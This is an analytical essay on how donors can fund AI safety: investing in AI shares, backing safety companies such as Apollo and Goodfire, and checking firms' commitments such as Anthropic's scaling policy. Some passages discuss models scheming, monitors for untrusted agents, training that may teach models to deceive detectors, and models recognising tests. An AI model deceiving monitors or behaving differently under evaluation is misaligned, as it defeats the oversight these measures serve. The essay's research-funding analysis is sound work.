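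If the money does arrive, charities may struggle to spend it well. If the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.1 billion a year, nearly 40 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI work in 2025. New organisations would start and existing ones would grow, but the last dollar probably wouldn't do as much good as the first.

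This weakens the case for other safety donors to buy AI shares now. If AI companies prosper, the field will probably have plenty of money from Anthropic's founders and staff. If AI shares crash, many of those donors will have less to give, and a donor who kept their savings in something else could rescue good projects that had lost their funding. In the example, if a dollar does 1 unit of good in the fast future and 2 in the slow one, AI shares yield 2.25 units per dollar and the neutral asset yields 3.

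### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic early on, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of the company or become biased in its favour. He also didn't want to take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely.

A reader later asked Wei Dai whether he regretted this, since the investment would have grown about 350-fold and he could have given the profits away. He said he didn't. He finds it hard to identify people or projects that he can confidently expect to do more good than harm, and he often came to regret his past attempts to direct resources to others. For example, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to build safe AI itself, he thought it should campaign for a pause. Now that it does, he worries that it gives too little attention to dangers other than misaligned AI and is too sure of its case. He fears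 that if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a backlash will make it harder to deal with the other risks.

Wei Dai questioned the worked example's assumption that giving does good on balance. He thought the giving would have to be clearly beneficial to justify the investment, and he didn't think it was. Suppose that a third of the donor's grants each do as much harm as each of the others does good. The expected yield then falls from 5.5 units to about 1.8 for AI shares, and from 4 to about 1.3 for the neutral asset. The shares are still better, but their advantage shrinks from 1.5 units to about 0.5, so much less harm from the investment itself would cancel it.

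A donor with more faith in safety charities could reasonably have decided differently, as Tallinn did. Roth Tran advises donors who worry about seeming to approve of a company to explain publicly that the investment is strategic. This may reassure other donors, but it doesn't reduce bias. Roth Tran recognized a version of that problem, noting that a foundation's staff may put less effort into fighting a company if their salaries depend on its shares.

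The strength of Wei Dai's objections also depends on when the donor invests. In 2021, an investor known for worrying about AI gave Anthropic credibility as well as money. Someone who buys a few thousand listed shares through a broker in 2026 gives the company neither. The purchase could still make the donor less willing to criticise Anthropic. It is also a weaker hedge than Tallinn's investment was, because so much of the money already promised to charity depends on the price of the same shares.

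## Can companies that sell safety products do the work donors want done?

Donors who buy shares in a frontier developer must wait for the profits and then find good uses for them. Funding a safety company is more direct, because its product might itself make AI less dangerous. Such a company might study how models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities before release, or monitor AI agents, which are models that independently carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Donors need to know how much of this work customers will pay for and whether it is the work that matters most for safety.

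### The case for safety companies

Supporters of these companies usually point first to their access to money. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $150 million in February 2026, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That is more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for all its grantees in 2025. A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a nonprofit can lose much of its budget when one of them changes its mind or, like the FTX Future Fund, collapses. A company with a promising business can approach dozens of investors. It can also offer its staff shares, which helps it compete with frontier developers for engineers.

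Customers also provide feedback. A company that sells monitoring software finds out within months which alarms engineers act on and which they switch off, whereas a nonprofit can spend years on a tool that its funders like but no AI company uses. The company may drop its original idea as a result, but supporters think this is often an improvement, because the idea may have been wrong. They add that nonprofits also have bad incentives, such as to choose projects that will please grantmakers or get into prestigious conferences.

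A product can also add a safeguard at a point that the AI developer doesn't control. When a bank's employee gives an AI agent a task, the request may pass through the bank's own software, a service that picks a model, and a filter for dangerous requests before it reaches the developer. A safety company can sell a check at any of these points, while researchers who only publish the idea for one have to hope that someone else will build it. Governments can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

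In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. He argues that security products helped the internet economy grow by letting people trust it, and he expects safety products to do the same for AI. His Safe AI Fund has backed Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computation takes place; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against cyberattacks.

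The comparison works best when the buyer would suffer the loss. A shop that leaks its customers' card numbers loses business, so it has a reason to pay for security. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the worst dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence and surveillance that makes authoritarian rule permanent. He thinks these need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

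### What customers and investors pay for

Say that a bank can buy a monitoring tool for $200,000, and that the tool reduces the chance of a $100 trillion global catastrophe by one in a million. The expected benefit to the world is

$100 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $100 million.

But if the bank's own share of the loss would be $10 billion, its expected benefit is only $10,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the tool. It will buy if the tool also prevents $500,000 worth of ordinary mistakes each year, and the world then gets the protection as a by-product.

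The company will put most of its effort into the part that customers can judge. If an agent deletes the wrong files, customers notice whether the monitor caught it. Agents that deliberately hide what they are doing may be rare today, and customers can't easily tell whether the monitor would detect one, so a company could neglect this problem for years without losing sales.

Goodfire's early pitch to customers was mostly about ordinary failures. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) cited a McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, lists uses including compliance, debugging, explaining decisions and removing political bias from foreign-trained models. Techniques developed for these purposes might also reveal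 a model's hidden aims, but they can satisfy a customer long before they reach that point.

Investors add pressure to grow. Only a handful of frontier developers exist. If six of them each paid $2 million a year for safety tests, the revenue would be $12 million, about 1 per cent of the $1.25 billion at which investors valued Goodfire in 2026. A company with such a valuation needs many more customers, and most of them will be businesses with ordinary problems. Serving them can easily draw the company away from its original mission.

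Some critics also think that unreliability is one of the few things holding AI back. If safety companies make agents dependable, businesses will use more of them, developers will earn more, and the race between developers may speed up. Supporters reply that developers are already racing for other reasons and that a small safety company adds almost nothing to the billions they spend. This is a good answer for a tool that only watches agents, but it is less convincing for a new training method, which frontier developers could use to build a more capable model.

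### A three-question test for grants

A donor considering a grant to a safety company can ask three questions about the work it would pay for:

1. Would a customer pay for it?
2. Would a venture investor fund it?
3. Who captures the benefit?

The first two questions are about additionality. They can have different answers, since investors sometimes pay for research that has no customers yet, and a product can have customers but too few to interest investors. The third is whether the public gains enough to justify charitable money.

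| Product | Would a customer pay? | Would a venture investor fund it? | Who captures the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool for coding agents | Yes, to prevent costly mistakes and security breaches | Yes | Mostly customers and the company's owners |
| Basic interpretability research | Rarely | Sometimes, in the hope of a later product | Everyone if the company publishes it, mainly the owners if not |
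| Pre-release test for dangerous capabilities | A few developers would | Probably not for this work alone | Mostly people who never buy anything from the company |

Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its output. Funding for this field shows how quickly the test's answers can change. Open Philanthropy was paying for such research in 2023, but the interpretability company Goodfire has since raised more than $200 million, so a donor should ask the second question again before every grant. Even now, investors are unlikely to pay for a long study whose only result would be that a popular technique doesn't work, although that result could save other researchers years of effort.

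Donors have the strongest reason to fund the pre-release test. An evaluator that discovers a model can help someone make a biological weapon protects people across the world who have no contract with it. The developer pays for some tests to find problems early or reassure regulators, but a very thorough test may delay its product. The monitoring tool needs donors' money least. They would probably do more good by funding a public collection of examples of deceptive behaviour, which every company could use to check its monitor.

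### Elicit and Apollo

Only a handful of safety companies have documented philanthropic roots, and most of the evidence comes from their own announcements. Companies publicise their funding rounds but often shut down or change direction quietly, so the record probably makes success look more common than it is. There are too few well-documented cases to support or rule out some critics' claim that safety startups almost always abandon their mission.

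Elicit began as a project of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split a hard question into smaller ones that people or machines could answer separately. This might help people supervise AI on tasks too complex to check as a whole. Ought's first grant from Open Philanthropy was $525,000, according to *Ought — General Support (2018)*. Open Philanthropy expected that this and a personal grant from the AI researcher Paul Christiano would let Ought hire up to three people. Another $1 million followed in 2019, according to Longterm Wiki, and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists a further $1,593,333. Jaan Tallinn gave $542,000 in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026). Another $358,000 in January 2023 brings the known grants to about $4 million, not counting Christiano's.

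Elicit uses language models to find scientific papers and extract information from them. In September 2023 it split from Ought to become a public benefit corporation and raised $9 million. Elicit said more than 200,000 researchers were using it each month by then, including some at drug companies and OpenAI. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, and most of its staff moved there. According to Ought (2023), three independent directors, including Christiano, decided on the sale with help from lawyers and an outside valuation. Ought kept shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, but it might start work again if Elicit made enough money for its investors.

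Donors therefore helped create a popular product, and a charity still has a claim on the profits. But the donors had paid for research they thought relevant to alignment, and the nonprofit they funded to do it became nearly dormant. Elicit helps people read papers faster, whether they work on safety or on making AI more powerful. Ought had already built Elicit before commercial investors arrived, so they weren't the original cause of this change.

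Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records another of $2,178,700 in May 2024, for a total of $3.7 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the AI Safety Fund also gave Apollo a grant for research on monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model.

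In January 2026 Apollo moved its work into a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Its main product, Watcher, monitors coding agents and lets a company enforce the same rules on all of them. Apollo set up a separate product team and planned to expand its research, which donors would continue to fund in part. It also reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first.

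The AI Safety Fund grant paid for research on much the same problem that Watcher addresses. This could be good, since the research may reach users sooner through a product than through a paper. Donors may also have subsidised the investors, depending on how much the company paid for the nonprofit's intellectual property. Apollo says it paid the full value set by an outside firm, but it hasn't published the figure.

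Apollo's announcement describes a purchase and mentions no shares for the nonprofit, whereas Ought kept a stake in Elicit. If a nonprofit sells its work to a company whose value then grows fiftyfold, $1 million in shares could become $50 million, less any dilution, while $1 million in cash would still be $1 million. But if the company fails, as most startups do, cash is better.

Investors also offered Apollo more money in its first investment round than it wanted to take. Its backers included the Safe AI Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, which made about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum. If these two had not invested, others probably would have, so they may matter more as owners than as sources of money.

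Luthien, a smaller organisation, says it became a company because grants came too slowly, it was still waiting for the tax authorities to let it receive tax-deductible donations, and its startup accelerator, Seldon Lab, accepted only for-profits. Seldon Lab is probably the Seldon Labs, PBC that SFF supported in 2025, so a charitable funder may have helped pay for a programme that excluded charities.

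### Goodfire

Goodfire hardly counts as a philanthropic company. Its only known philanthropic connection is to Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with an attached venture fund, whose founder discussed Goodfire as a case of "career grants" on The Delphi Podcast. Venture investors led every funding round, and the rounds raised $207 million in total ($7 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in 2026). Goodfire is therefore good evidence that investors will pay for interpretability, but we can learn little from it about what grants can do.

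Goodfire has also hired people from organisations that donors supported. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, now leads a team of interpretability researchers at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Open Philanthropy had funded Apollo partly to work on interpretability. If Goodfire keeps publishing such work, investors are now paying for research that donors used to fund, and donors can spend their money elsewhere. Goodfire says it will continue to invest in basic research.

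Goodfire's early product was meant to help developers understand and edit models, but by 2026 the company was putting more effort into training them. It used its tools to guide the reinforcement learning of one language model. Goodfire says this halved the model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, which made the model more truthful and easier to sell.

Some researchers worry that this kind of training could make the tools people need for checking models unreliable. If a detector finds an internal pattern that usually accompanies deception, and training penalises the model whenever that pattern appears, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way that produces a different pattern. The detector would give the same reassuring result in both cases.

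Goodfire says it knows about this risk and is managing it. Its defenders point out that it tries to sort a training step's proposed changes by meaning and then chooses which ones to apply, rather than simply rewarding a model for passing the detector. It isn't yet clear whether this will be enough to solve the problem in more capable models.

We also can't tell whether commercial pressure led Goodfire in this direction. In its article on "intentional design", Goodfire presents the training work as a way to guide new models to share human values, and its scientists might have pursued it even without investors. A donor who thinks the method is dangerous should be concerned either way. Interpretability research can be hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, and a nonprofit that published the same method would make it available to even more developers.

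### Mechanize

Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, a research group known largely for its data and forecasts on AI progress. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $4,132,488 over two years for Epoch, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise computer tasks. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu says the goal is "to fully automate work", as quoted in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize's customers are the leading AI developers, according to Teal's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*.

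In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, giving up about 1.8 per cent of the company, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. Few safety companies can offer founders terms like these, so people who learn about AI in a donor-funded group may have strong financial reasons to use their knowledge elsewhere.

Mechanize has always been open about wanting to automate work, and there is no public record of a safety grant to the company, so this isn't mission drift in the usual sense. Donors had helped fund Epoch, which employed Mechanize's founders while they built their expertise and reputation. Epoch has continued its research without them, so most of what the donors paid for remains.

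Mechanize probably didn't create its market either. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, which builds similar "training gyms" for AI agents, raised $43 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. With so much commercial money available, frontier developers could have bought training environments from another company, so Epoch's donors may have sped up AI only slightly by supporting Mechanize's founders. A contract could hardly have stopped the founders from starting Mechanize, since a grant agreement can restrict how an organisation spends its money but not what its staff do after they leave.

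### Evaluators paid by the companies they test

Apollo tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among them, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, Foresight Institute's profile of Apollo's chief executive. An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report could lose it the next contract or the access it needs for its research. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, many of which proved far riskier than their ratings suggested.

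Watcher gives Apollo a second conflict of interest. The product treats coding agents as untrusted, so Apollo may sell more of it if its own tests show that agents are dangerous. Apollo could then have one reason to be lenient with a developer it tests and another to make agents in general sound alarming. There is no public evidence that it has distorted a finding in either direction, but outsiders would probably never know if an evaluator left something out of a report before publication.

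Ownership can create a similar problem. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. If Goodfire published an assessment of Claude, one of its shareholders would have an interest in the result. The investment is still useful to safety if it helps Goodfire build better tools, but someone without a stake in either company should check any assessment of Claude that Goodfire publishes.

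In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need to work inside the developer, with the same access as employees. It said that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also called for public reports that assess specific claims. Such reports would make a lenient evaluator easier to spot, since other experts could compare its conclusions with the evidence. However, evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them. Apollo would also gain business if developers adopted its proposal.

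Donors can make evaluators more independent by replacing some of the developers' money. If an evaluator costs $6 million a year to run and gets $2 million from each of three developers, losing one developer cuts its budget by a third. If donors pay half the costs and each developer pays $1 million, losing one cuts the budget by only a sixth. Donors and developers could also pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator, so that no developer picks its own. Under either arrangement, a developer can still refuse to give the evaluator access unless the law or a contract requires it.

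### When a grant helps and when it subsidises investors

Grants are most useful before anyone can tell whether there will be a product. Ought received its first grant five years before Elicit raised commercial money, and Apollo received its startup grant about two and a half years before its first investment round. Investors might have backed Apollo earlier if it had asked, since Goodfire raised $7 million from investors in 2024. But they would probably have wanted a product plan, while the grant let Apollo concentrate on research and testing.

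Once investors are interested, a grant is more likely to free up the company's own money for other uses, as a grant restricted to safety could have done at OpenAI. The company's owners gain from this. If a donor gives $1 million for work the company had already budgeted for, and investors own 25 per cent, about $250,000 of the gain belongs to the investors and $750,000 to the founders and staff. The grant may achieve nothing even if the donor can show exactly how the company spent it.

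The donor could instead spend the $1 million on the public collection of deceptive behaviour described above. If the company wouldn't have built it otherwise, and the grant terms keep it public, rivals and university researchers can use it too. The company's owners will still gain something, because their engineers will learn from the project, but that is reasonable when nobody else would have funded the work.

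Donors can also act as customers. There may be no customer for a thorough test of a powerful model that anyone can download, especially if its developer has no interest in the result. A donor could hire a safety company to run the test and publish the findings, which would give the company revenue for work that is useful to the public. The price should cover no more than the cost of the work and a normal profit, or the donor will again be subsidising the owners.

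Whether a grant makes a difference can depend on the project as well as the company. After Apollo's oversubscribed funding round, a grant for Watcher's ordinary features would mostly have replaced investors' money. A grant for a published study of scheming could still have made a difference if Apollo did the study in addition to the research it already planned.

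## How can a funder check that a company keeps its safety commitments?

Much of what a funder hopes to get from an AI company depends on promises the company may make, such as spending part of its computing power on safety research, letting outsiders test its models, or stopping training if its safeguards fall behind. These promises are easy to make, but they can become hard to keep a year or two later, when a rival has a better product. Before relying on one, a funder should work out whether anyone would notice if the company broke it.

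### Three tests for a promise

A funder can ask three questions about any commitment:

1. Is it specific enough to break?
2. Can an outsider see the evidence?
3. Does a breach cost the company anything?

A company that promises to "test models thoroughly before release" can hardly break that promise, because it decides what counts as thorough. It could instead promise to give a named testing group the final model for 15 working days before release and to publish the group's summary unedited. Anyone can then check the dates, and the testers can object if the company cuts their time short. Even so, the company loses little by breaking this promise unless it faces penalties under a contract or law, or its customers punish it.

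The chance of discovery matters as much as the penalty. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company $50 million in delayed sales, and that breaking it would cost $100 million if anyone found out. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding out, the expected cost of a breach is

0.2 × $100 million = $20 million,

and a company that cared only about money would break the promise. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected cost is $60 million and the company would keep it. Most managers care about more than money, but a funder needs the written promise mainly for the day when those managers have left or changed their minds.

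### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and alignment researchers need a lot of it to experiment on large models.

The figure sounds exact, but the promise was much looser than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by that July, so that the team could expect the use of 20,000. If OpenAI had a million chips four years later, the team's share would be

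20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 per cent.

OpenAI also did not announce a yearly minimum, so it could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

Outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI didn't publish its total compute or how it divided it. Their information comes from insiders. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that it never received close to 20 per cent. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

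OpenAI lost some respected researchers over the episode and received a few weeks of bad publicity. It lost no money, because the promise was a public announcement that gave no funder a right to claim anything back. A funder with a contract could have asked for a quarterly statement of how many chip-hours the team used and how many the company used in total, which would have revealed the shortfall within months.

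### Outside testing and the White House commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first was to have both staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. The commitments listed risks to look for, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did not specify how long the outsiders would have, how much access they would get or what the company had to do if they found something, so a brief test by one outside consultant could arguably have met the requirement for outside testing.

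Evidence of outside testing is easier to get than evidence about OpenAI's compute was, because people outside the company know whether the testing took place. Developers often name their testers when they release a model, and a tester can contradict a false account. But the White House set no penalty for breaking any of the eight commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of whether companies kept those commitments. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming or has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that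 it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, which limits the average to 21 per cent. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

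The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was high, at 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. Vague wording made other indicators hard to score. The two researchers initially disagreed in 117 of the 480 cases, nearly a quarter, even though they applied the same criteria to public documents. When careful readers can't agree on whether a company kept a promise, the company can more easily claim that it did.

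A company can score zero without having broken its word, because it may have good security but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. A point doesn't prove much either, since a company can earn one while breaking other promises. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with advancing AI safety research while it was reportedly refusing compute to its own alignment team. That was reasonable under their rubric, because OpenAI had published safety research and the 20 per cent pledge wasn't among the White House commitments. But a funder who relied on the ranking would have missed the broken promise that mattered most to alignment researchers. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

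The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index*, from December 2025, graded eight developers, and none got above a C+. Its reviewers judged safety practices in general rather than whether companies kept their White House commitments. No comparable study has checked those commitments against evidence from 2025 or 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a set of if-then rules until 2026. If a model became capable enough to help amateurs make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

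The company's promise to pause followed from these rules, and it has changed a good deal since 2023.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | If its models outgrew its safety procedures | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If a model in training needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready | A rival passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
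| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant rivals had strong safety measures, and its own fell short | Losing the lead, or rivals with weak safety measures |

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states the condition more exactly. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also gave a numerical measure for comparing the two models.

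Anthropic's pledge was specific, but outsiders could do little to check or enforce it. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders saw summaries after the decision. A breach would have embarrassed the company but triggered no penalty. A footnote that many readers evidently missed also allowed an exception, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government for regulation.

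Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general pledge with conditional ones. One applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This pledge holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

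The conditions don't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic is roughly level with several rivals and at least one of them is careless. In that case, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a "significant lead" may be rare and brief.

Anthropic retained some commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. It promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and keep a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not "hard commitments".

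### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that it should not slow down alone. It added that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

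Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in the post announcing the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but this doesn't show that they could really help someone build a weapon. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments to act, but governments didn't. It also expects the highest security levels to be impossible without government help.

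Another argument for the change, largely unrelated to competitors, is that it may at least make the company more candid about dangers. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't quite crossed it. Under the new policy, the company can admit to a danger and carry on.

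Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

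One critic replied in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's employees had created that impression. He recalled that in almost every conversation he had with them, they called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong then reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

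Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, take a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to think that an honest, weaker promise was better than a strong one it wouldn't keep. They worry, though, that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

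Karnofsky reads the policy's text correctly, but the critics are right about how people understood it. The footnote is a poor excuse to give a donor or an employee who relied on what staff told them. The argument that the new policy is more honest also defends the company's future conduct better than its past conduct, because it assumes the old promise was unrealistic while people were relying on it.

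### Promises a company can rewrite

Anthropic could drop a commitment in its old policy without breaching the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. A company with this power can always amend a rule before breaking it, so outsiders may never see a breach even if the commitment has little effect.

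Earlier, smaller changes followed a similar pattern. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

The most important example is a threshold that Anthropic removed in the February rewrite of its policy. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned AI to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model hadn't crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The rewrite came two weeks later and kept only a much higher threshold.

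Anthropic had reasons for each change, and some were good. Rushed tests are often unreliable, for example. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, even though it had concluded that the old rule didn't require one. In April 2026 it made the policy stricter by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But all three earlier changes made the rules easier for the company to satisfy.

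If a company can change its safety policy alone, a funder should read the policy as a description of what the managers currently intend. To get more than that, the funder needs a promise that the company can't change alone, such as a contract that lets the company strengthen its policy at any time but requires 12 months' notice before weakening it. If a new model takes six months to build and release, the old rule would still apply to any model already under way, but a badly written rule would also stay in force for a year.

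Anthropic has since slowed down, though no pledge clearly required it to. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after its stock market listing, Dario Amodei announced a delay to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the decision. A delay so soon after the listing suggests that the managers will make some sacrifices for safety even with new shareholders watching.

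But an outsider can't verify much of this. Anthropic set both the original start date and the standard it now wants to meet, and it will decide when it has met that standard. News reports also differ on what has stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, rather than a delay in training one. Before giving the company credit, a funder would need to know whether it has paused releases, delayed training, or both.

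Earlier in November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. This is thin evidence, but if the summary is accurate, the new policy still has some practical effect.

### Who checks, and what they can see

Even if a promise passes the first test, someone still has to check the evidence on whether the company is keeping it. Possible checkers differ in how much of that evidence they can see and how free they are to report it.

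| Method | What the checker sees | Who controls the check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published report | Everything, but readers see only what the company includes | The company | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Outside testing | Usually a finished or nearly finished model | The company, which grants access | Problems during training or internal use |
| Compliance audit | Records and procedures | Usually the company, which hires the auditor | Whether the safeguards work |
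| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, with access like an employee's | The company, unless a law or contract protects them | What staff keep from them |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they come across in their jobs | Nobody | Problems that staff don't notice or are afraid to report |
| Audit required by law | Whatever the law opens to the auditor | The government | Anything the law doesn't cover |

Self-published reports can be detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into eight claims, each of which an expert can dispute. It also lists weaknesses in that argument, including that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has questioned the method of one of these reports while agreeing that the risk is low. Outsiders can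 challenge the reasoning in such a report, but they have to take the company's data on trust.

Anthropic also grades its own progress on the roadmap. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system. The goal was fairly specific and had a deadline. But Anthropic ran both the system and the bounty and compared the results itself, and it could make the outsiders easier to beat by paying them less to find flaws.

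An outside reviewer can make a company's assessment of itself more credible. Anthropic's policy sets sensible conditions for reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their revenue must not come entirely from Anthropic and similar developers. They see nearly everything, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. A funder could copy these terms into its own contracts. However, the February version of the policy required a review only if a model was highly capable and Anthropic had removed important information from the public report. Anthropic and its governing bodies decided whether those two conditions were met.

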